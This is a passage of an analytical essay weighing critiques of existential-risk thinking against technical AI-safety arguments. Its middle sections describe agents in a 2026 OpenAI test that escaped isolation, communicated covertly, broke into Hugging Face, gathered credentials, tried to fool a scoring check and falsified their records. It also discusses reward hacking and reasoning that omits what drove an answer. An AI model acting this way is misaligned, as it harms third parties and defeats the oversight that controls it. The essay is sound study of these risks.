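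Some people in the field have thought about competition. In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander, who is widely read among effective altruists, published "Meditations on Moloch", an essay on how competition forces people to sacrifice things they value, with capitalism among the examples. In 2020 researchers at Bostrom's institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. Both come from people who expect markets to continue, so Schuster and Woods are right about how far the criticism goes.

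They say less about why a different system would be safer. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, yet it built the world's largest nuclear arsenal and ran a huge secret programme to make biological weapons. Rivalry between states produced those dangers, and abolishing capitalism would not necessarily end that rivalry. Their argument is stronger for fossil fuels and AI, which private companies sell for profit.

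### The paperclip company

In 2017, four years before Schuster and Woods called the paperclip maximiser a capitalist fever dream, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the argument in full in an essay for BuzzFeed News. He began with a similar story told by Elon Musk, in which an AI that must pick as many strawberries as possible covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because their own companies already behaved this way, pursuing growth with total focus and little regard for the damage. When technologists try to imagine superintelligence, he wrote, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

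The comparison holds in several respects. A company can do great harm without anyone in it wishing to, because managers reward whatever raises a number such as quarterly profit. It can also resist restraint, as tobacco companies did for decades by casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. That record makes it easier to believe that a clever system could serve a bad goal at everyone's expense.

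A company, however, is made of people and needs living customers. Its employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a court can break it up. Bostrom's machine depends on nobody, and it is dangerous because it can outthink everyone who might stop it. No company has ever been able to do that. The problem also arises outside capitalism. A famous Soviet cartoon showed a factory that met its nail quota, which was set by weight, by making a single gigantic nail.

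Chiang also argued that such a machine would lack insight, the ability to evaluate whether its goal makes sense. Bostrom would agree that it never does this, but he would deny that it has to in order to be good at achieving its goal. Chiang may have explained why the story occurred to people in Silicon Valley. But if companies do tend to pursue the wrong targets, we also have reason to worry about letting them build very powerful machines, so his essay can support the fear he meant to reduce.

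### *Democratising Risk*

Cremer was working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they first released *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They accept that the study of extinction is important and overdue, but criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future). They acknowledge that not every publication in this tradition explicitly supports every part of the approach, but say that the most widely read ones include much of it.

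Cremer and Kemp argue that hardly anyone outside the field shares this combination of views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 who replied were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unpopular views can be true, but they object that a small group, funded by a few very rich people, is advising governments about risks that everyone will bear. By their count, the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had by December 2021 granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

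Toby Ord wants to postpone settling disagreements about values until humanity has reached "existential security". People would then hold a "Long Reflection" to work out together what they want from the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. Someone has to decide now which futures count as dystopias, and a measure that makes extinction less likely may make tyranny more likely. This seems right, but they accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, so the objection is weaker the more closely Ord's plan is limited to preventing it.

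They propose four changes:

- Researchers should study the causes of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what kind of society is best.
- They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly.
- They should borrow from climate science and disaster research, which look beyond the hazard itself to how exposed and vulnerable people are, and to the harm that a response might do.
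- They should recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and put policy proposals before citizens' assemblies and a wider public.

The last proposal is the most ambitious, and the evidence for it is mixed. Cremer and Kemp rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a theorem and computer models to argue that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the most able individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and doesn't support that claim. Cremer and Kemp also say that the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. But in 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that a majority of the Americans they surveyed would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Citizens who spend weeks hearing evidence may answer differently from survey respondents, which is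 a reason to prefer assemblies to polls.

A longtermist will add that future people can't attend an assembly. If they matter as much as Bostrom thinks, a vote among the living leaves out nearly everyone affected. But someone alive has to speak for them in any case, and it isn't obvious that a philosopher would do it better than an assembly whose members have a stake in the future through their grandchildren.

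In December 2021 Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper had been the most emotionally draining one she and her co-author had ever written, and that it had cost them friends and collaborators. She said some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear that donors would stop funding the pair or their institutions. Outsiders can't check these private conversations, and the published version thanks almost two dozen reviewers. Some forum commenters welcomed the criticism, while others found the paper poorly argued. Even if no donor intended to punish anyone, researchers who depend on a few donors have reason to be careful. The collapse of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange in 2022 showed another danger of this dependence. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to longtermist projects, and in 2024, as Grba recounts, he was sentenced to 25 years in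 prison for fraud and related crimes.

### Consent and the volcano

On The Good Robot, Schuster describes a lecture by a well-known existential-risk scholar, whom he doesn't name. The speaker suggested that people might learn to trigger volcanic eruptions to cool the atmosphere. According to Schuster, the speaker never mentioned the people who live beside the volcanoes, who in most cases are Indigenous islanders. Schuster thinks they should be the first to guide such a plan. He was astonished by how seldom the field mentions consent, consultation and participation, which he regards as the "basic social glue" that makes the world less risky.

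Many volcanoes are on continents, so the geography is exaggerated, but the concern is reasonable. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two and drove tens of thousands of Aeta, the Indigenous people of the mountain's slopes, from their homes. Anyone planning to repeat that cooling on purpose would also be planning to displace people again.

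Objections from local people have already stopped a much smaller project. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment on reflecting sunlight. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, protested that nobody had consulted them. An advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Supporters of the research regret the loss of knowledge, while opponents think the delay allowed a debate that should have come first.

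Consent is a more demanding standard than democracy. Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate and then decide, for example by majority vote, but a majority could vote to set off the volcano against the wishes of the people who live there. Schuster's standard of consent would protect them. However, changing the climate affects everyone, and if every affected community had to agree, nobody could ever do it. The same requirement would block any treaty that one country disliked.

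Bostrom takes the opposite view for the most extreme dangers. If one malicious person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, he writes, a state that refused to monitor its citizens to protect their privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* calls for collective decision-making and consent on a planetary scale, perhaps through some kind of planetary government, but admits that people still have to invent it, so Schuster and Woods don't yet have an answer for a country that refuses.

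### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, and that this benefits the companies causing that harm. Grba, for example, says leading firms warn that advanced AI could be an existential danger, then argue that only established companies with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. In his view, the warnings make these firms look responsible and help keep out competitors, while outsiders still can't inspect their work.

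The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of this claim in a 2025 *PNAS* paper. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

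This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of concern, so that one worry pushes out another. But the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, not what years of news coverage might do. They also didn't test how donors divide their money or what ministers put on an agenda. Ministers have limited time, so one issue could still push out another there. Before the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, more than a hundred organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

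In 2024, concern about catastrophe didn't stop California from legislating on the present harms of AI. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in the preceding weeks he had signed more than a dozen other bills on subjects such as deepfakes. Many people who worry about extinction supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. This split counts against treating the companies and the people who fear extinction as a single interest, though Grba could reply that the companies had willingly talked about danger before anyone proposed a law.

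Grba presented his paper in 2025, so the events of 2026 partly test it. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing and reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

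A critic can say that this is just what Grba described. The companies announced a danger, and this led to an agreement that they signed without a vote by any legislature or citizens' assembly. If the leading companies also agreed on how fast to move, they might protect their own position as well as the public.

A defender can answer that slowing down costs a company money, and that Amodei made his appeal after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company's systems that July. Inviting outside evaluators would also reduce the secrecy Grba objects to, if they were free to publish their findings. And if the warnings were meant to get the government to shut out competitors, a voluntary accord did little to help, because it grants no licences and doesn't bind companies that didn't sign.

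## How the critiques compare with technical AI-safety arguments

Warnings about AI could be true even if they benefit the companies that build it. Researchers who study how AI systems go wrong have a four-premise argument for concern that doesn't depend on anyone's motives for repeating it. Several of the people who developed it, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, have transhumanist hopes, but the argument includes no claims about human enhancement or the distant future.

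1. Companies are building AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little human help, and the systems are improving.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. For a wide range of goals, it is useful to have more resources, more access and continued operation.
4. The people who oversee a system may fail to notice what it is doing, or fail to stop it in time.

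If all four are true, an AI system could do serious harm that nobody asked for, and the system would be harder to stop as it became more capable. A "goal" here means an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about in varied circumstances, whether or not the system has desires or feelings.

The first premise is the easiest to measure. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the length of task a system could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every seven months. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months.

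The second premise comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score differs from what the developers wanted, the system learns to get the score. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points without finishing the race. A correct score doesn't guarantee the right result either. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored the coin and ran to the right.

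The third premise is called instrumental convergence, and a fork in a road illustrates it. Suppose the left path leads to one outcome, in which somebody switches the agent off, and the right path leads to a choice of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves the agent's goal, turning right is the better choice three times out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it is better 99 times out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general theorems of this kind in 2021. The theorems assume that the agent always chooses the best action and that its goals are drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals at random. The theorems therefore give a reason to watch for the tendency, but they can't be used to determine how strong it will be in any actual system.

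Grba objects that software built to pursue a predefined goal has no reason to define domination for itself and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. The instrumental convergence argument doesn't require this, because a system could seek control as a means to its predefined goal. A system that took control of a power station to keep its calculations running would leave people without electricity even if it didn't value control for its own sake.

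The four premises establish the danger of an accident, possibly a very bad one, but an existential catastrophe requires something more. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, considers a superintelligence that people could hardly stop, and adds that a less capable system might be dangerous enough. Another possibility is that people come to depend on AI too heavily to do without it.

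### Which of the critics' targets the argument needs

| Assumption that critics attack | Does the technical argument need it? |
|---|---|
| Humanity ought to become posthuman | No. Someone who wants people to stay as they are can accept all four premises. |
| Vast numbers of future people outweigh those now alive | No. Harm to living people is enough. |
| Intelligence is what gives a life its value | No. The argument needs only a notion of capability, meaning how well a system gets results. |
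| Researchers can calculate the probability of extinction | In part. They need to judge that the danger is likely enough to act on. |
| Humanity has common values that a machine could share | In part. Calling a system misaligned requires some answer to whose goals count. |

The main targets of *Calamity Theory* and Colebrook's essay are in the first three rows, so most of their objections don't apply to the technical argument. They do apply to a claim people often add to it, that reducing this danger should come before nearly everything else. That claim usually relies on the value of the far future.

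The last two rows are harder to dismiss. Judging likelihood depends on evidence about real systems, and that evidence changed a great deal in 2026.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran many agents, each a copy of a model working alone on a task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

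METR found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared software service into a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be used in that way. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

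Early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026) in July, described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. According to METR, however, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours. But they had read a paper about the test and, judging by their messages, assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. Much of their later activity was aimed at fooling that check, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for information about it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include such a check.

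This fits the second premise closely. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks by permitted means, but their behaviour tended towards a passing score by any means. According to OpenAI, complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training then reinforced some of the cheating. METR did not examine that training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour in incidents like this.

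Instrumental convergence also has some support. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords, access and information that would be useful to the whole group. The evidence is limited because these were hacking tests, where gaining access to computers was close to the assigned job. An agent that did the same while booking train tickets would be much better evidence.

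Oversight failed through ordinary human error. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in July didn't understand the significance of what the team had seen. They rebuilt the service, and the agents soon had a new board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had programs that read agents' written reasoning and raise an alarm, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents had also falsified parts of their records, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

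Afterwards OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, though nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figure. This is encouraging because it suggests that available precautions can help a lot. It also means that OpenAI had those precautions and left them off while it tested a more dangerous model.

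METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for free.

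The incident supports the premises about training and oversight well, but the premise about instrumental convergence less well. It doesn't show that AI systems could overpower everyone, because people eventually stopped these agents and the damage was recoverable.

### Apes, anecdotes and controls

Researchers had reported alarming behaviour by AI systems well before 2026, and some of the evidence was poor. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. All the authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they say they want better methods because they take those dangers seriously.

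Early ape-language research had some remarkable successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, recorded and counted everything Nim signed and discovered that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. In his longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly begged for an orange. Researchers had remembered striking examples like "water bird" but forgotten thousands of meaningless signs.

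Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on "scheming", by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Much of it relies on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired an online worker and got him to solve a CAPTCHA by falsely claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher suggested hiring a worker and browsed the web for the model.

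Other studies lack a proper comparison. In one, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. Several experiments gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be switched off, and reported that it sometimes followed the first. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model is just as inconsistent when told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, the original result is little evidence of a wish to survive.

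A 2025 experiment by Anthropic comes closer to the standard they want. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, once without help and once with a hint at the answer, such as a note that a professor thought it was C. The version without the hint was a control that showed what the model would otherwise have answered. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

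Summerfield and colleagues criticise this study too. Experts disagree about how far a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its answer, so nobody knows how often an honest model would mention the hint. That is a good reason not to call the omission deceit. (They also reverse the result at one point, writing that models fail to mention the hint 20 to 30 per cent of the time.) But the omission matters for oversight even if it isn't deceit, because someone who monitors a system by reading its reasoning will miss whatever the reasoning leaves out. The July agents were easier to monitor this way because they wrote quite openly about the break-in. They may have done so because an attack that lasts for days is hard to carry out without notes.

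The Hugging Face incident avoids some of these faults because nobody invented a story to tempt the agents, and METR counted what they did. But it was one event rather than an experiment, and both accounts illustrate it with striking quotations, which is why people remember the swan.

The warning about language also applies to OpenAI's account, which says that one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, received the message "GO" from another agent and "forgot its initial qualms". A plainer description is that the new message affected what the agent did next more than its earlier text did. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is useful when the setting is fictional, but Hugging Face's computers were real. Actions on a real system have real effects even if the agent is playing a role,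 and people can assess those effects without knowing the agent's inner state.

### Dreyfus and the lived world

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* repeats Hubert Dreyfus's claim that general intelligence needs a lived world. That claim raises a more basic doubt about whether machines can become capable enough for the first premise to matter.

Dreyfus made his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most AI programs applied explicit rules to stored facts. Drawing on Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people don't think this way. A woman who walks into a restaurant notices the menu because she has a body that gets hungry and years of habit. She doesn't have to search a list of facts to work out that the menu matters and the number of ceiling tiles doesn't. A program that used rules to decide what was relevant would need more rules to decide when those applied,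 and so on. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, and attempts to write down common sense as rules had little success.

Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of text and from practice at tasks, so the regress of rules doesn't arise in the same form. Dreyfus later considered learning networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared our bodies and needs.

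His claim could be about performance or understanding. As a prediction about performance, it now looks weak. Summerfield and colleagues remark that the first non-human agent to master natural language was an AI system rather than an ape. The July agents had no bodies, yet they found previously unknown flaws in unfamiliar software, divided the work and changed their approach over several days. They must have had some way to pick out what was relevant.

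A defender of Dreyfus could point to the agents' mistakes. They spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. One treated "GO" from another agent as authorisation, although anyone with work experience would know that a colleague can't authorise serious wrongdoing. These look like the errors of a system that handles details very well but understands its situation poorly. Their record therefore counts against Dreyfus on performance but gives him some support on understanding.

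That support doesn't make the systems safer. A machine that can break into a company but can't tell who is entitled to give it orders is more dangerous than one that can do both. Schuster and Woods come close to this point when they write that it may be impossible to align human values with an entity that has no existential condition. If they are right, Dreyfus's argument is a reason to accept the second premise, and so it supports concern about AI.

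### Whose values?

The critics' objection about values applies to technical work better than any of their others. Schuster and Woods point out that even if engineers learned to build ethics into a machine, people would still disagree about what those ethics should be. Grba complains that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* assumes that human interests are universal and free of conflict. This is unfair to Russell, who spends much of a chapter on how a machine should weigh the preferences of different people, including envious and sadistic ones. The complaint does apply to the slogan "aligned with human values", which suggests that there is one set of values to align with.

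Defining "aligned" as only doing what a system's operators intend removes part of the problem. The July agents failed that standard and nearly everyone else's, so people could call them misaligned without settling a moral dispute. But a surveillance system that did what a dictator intended would also count as aligned. Who controls AI systems matters more as engineers get better at making them obey.

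In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, instead of looking for the true moral theory. Researchers on pluralistic alignment are trying to put this into practice. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three approaches, which differ in how a chatbot should answer a question such as whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives.

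- **Overton pluralism:** the chatbot sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the chatbot answers from a particular standpoint, such as Catholic ethics, when the user asks it to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the chatbot's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If 70 per cent of people are in favour, so are 70 per cent of its answers.

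Each approach requires someone to make a decision. In the first, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. In the second, someone has to decide whether a user may choose the standpoint of a white supremacist. In the third, the designers have to choose a population, and the approach would reproduce that population's prejudices.

Ordinary training makes such decisions too, often without anyone noticing. Developers commonly show people two answers at a time, ask which is better, and combine the results into a single score for each answer. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can amount to a Borda count, a voting method in which each person's last choice gets no points, the next gets one, and so on. Suppose that 100 people rank three answers:

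| | 60 people | 40 people | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | first | third | 120 |
| **Answer B** | second | first | 140 |
| **Answer C** | third | second | 40 |

If the raters compare every pair equally often, training favours B, although 60 per cent of them prefer A to both alternatives. B may well be the better choice, since nobody puts it last. A majority vote, also a respectable method, would choose A. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Better engineering can't remove this difficulty, but engineers can say which method they used and why.

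The public can also help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The experiment involved the kind of participation Schuster asks for, but Anthropic chose to consult only Americans and controlled how the result was used.

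Pluralism is easier for an AI system when it only talks than when it has to act. A chatbot can describe five views about assisted dying, but a hospital's AI system either orders the drug or doesn't. When people disagree about an action, someone needs the authority to decide, and the losing side needs a way to appeal or to change the rule later. Courts, elections and professional bodies exist for this purpose. A training method can't replace them, because people will also disagree about the method.

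Sauchelli asks who "us" refers to in the phrase "an existential risk to us". No AI system could be one of us if each of us is essentially a human organism, but if we are essentially minds, a future AI system with a mind enough like ours perhaps could be, and its survival might count as ours. He wants a definition that includes our distant descendants and excludes a machine that kills us, and finds that writers on existential risk have rarely given one.

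### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some philosophers and AI researchers have tried to bring the two camps together. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) begins by noting that people often separate existential risks from social ones, such as discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. She mentions an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider existentially serious. Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of risk may be connected.

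In the usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up and interact until society is so fragile that one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. An electrical grid can fail in this way when one power station goes down and its load shifts to others that are already near their limits, so they fail in turn.

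In her illustration, set in 2040, AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could cope with any one of these problems, but by the time a crisis comes, the combination has weakened the institutions that would normally deal with it.

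If she is right, someone who works on deepfakes or surveillance may also be reducing existential risk, and there is less reason to argue over which danger deserves attention. But she doesn't say how much damage would bring society to the threshold, and leaves that question to other research. Societies have survived combinations of war, epidemic and economic ruin that were worse than much of her scenario. Critics might also object to valuing work on present harms for reducing existential risk, since discrimination by an AI system wrongs the person who loses a job or a loan whether or not it ever contributes to a collapse.

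In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a catastrophe could happen slowly, without a collapse or a machine rebellion. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also, less visibly, because these systems can't run without human work. American workers receive around 60 per cent of national income and spend much of it, so companies have to make things that workers want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content.

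AI could remove that dependence. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike handing decisions to AI have a reason to do it. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies produce less for them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that have grown rich on AI can then spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but no longer direct anything important, from a worse one, in which they can't afford food or land because machines use the resources more profitably.

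In this scenario, every AI system might do exactly what its owner intends. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent the outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Their argument comes close to Schuster and Woods's complaint that the field has no critique of capitalism. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a category of its own. It places much of the remedy outside the laboratory, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people who lose their work can still meet their needs.

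A historian of slavery would object that plantation owners in the Caribbean depended completely on human labour, and this didn't make them serve the interests of the people who did the work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things and say they aren't claiming that present systems are just. They can add that dependence gave even enslaved people some power, as the revolution in Haiti showed, and that machines could take away this last source of power. The objection still suggests that human labour protects people much better when they also have rights.

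The dispute over "potential" also applies to the milder outcome. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Ord, call the loss of control an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards don't fall. A critic who distrusts that word can describe the same harm as the end of self-government, without relying on a theory about what humanity might become.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both papers as technologically deterministic. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, strike and vote. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

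Jedlička overstates how passive people are in the two accounts. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that those who resist may lose the power to do so. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work, and events in 2026 offer some evidence for each side. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its training, which is the kind of corrective feedback Jedlička has in mind. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and the pause does not help people whose labour is no longer needed.

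*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review by Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, covers mostly peer-reviewed papers and finds a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as making them resist misleading inputs and explaining how they reach their answers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk may exclude researchers who don't share that concern, mislead the public about the field and provoke resistance to useful precautions. The emphasis on peer review affects what they found, since much of the research on scheming appears first in blog posts and preprints. Within that limit, they show that a person can spend a career making AI systems safer without holding any view about human extinction.
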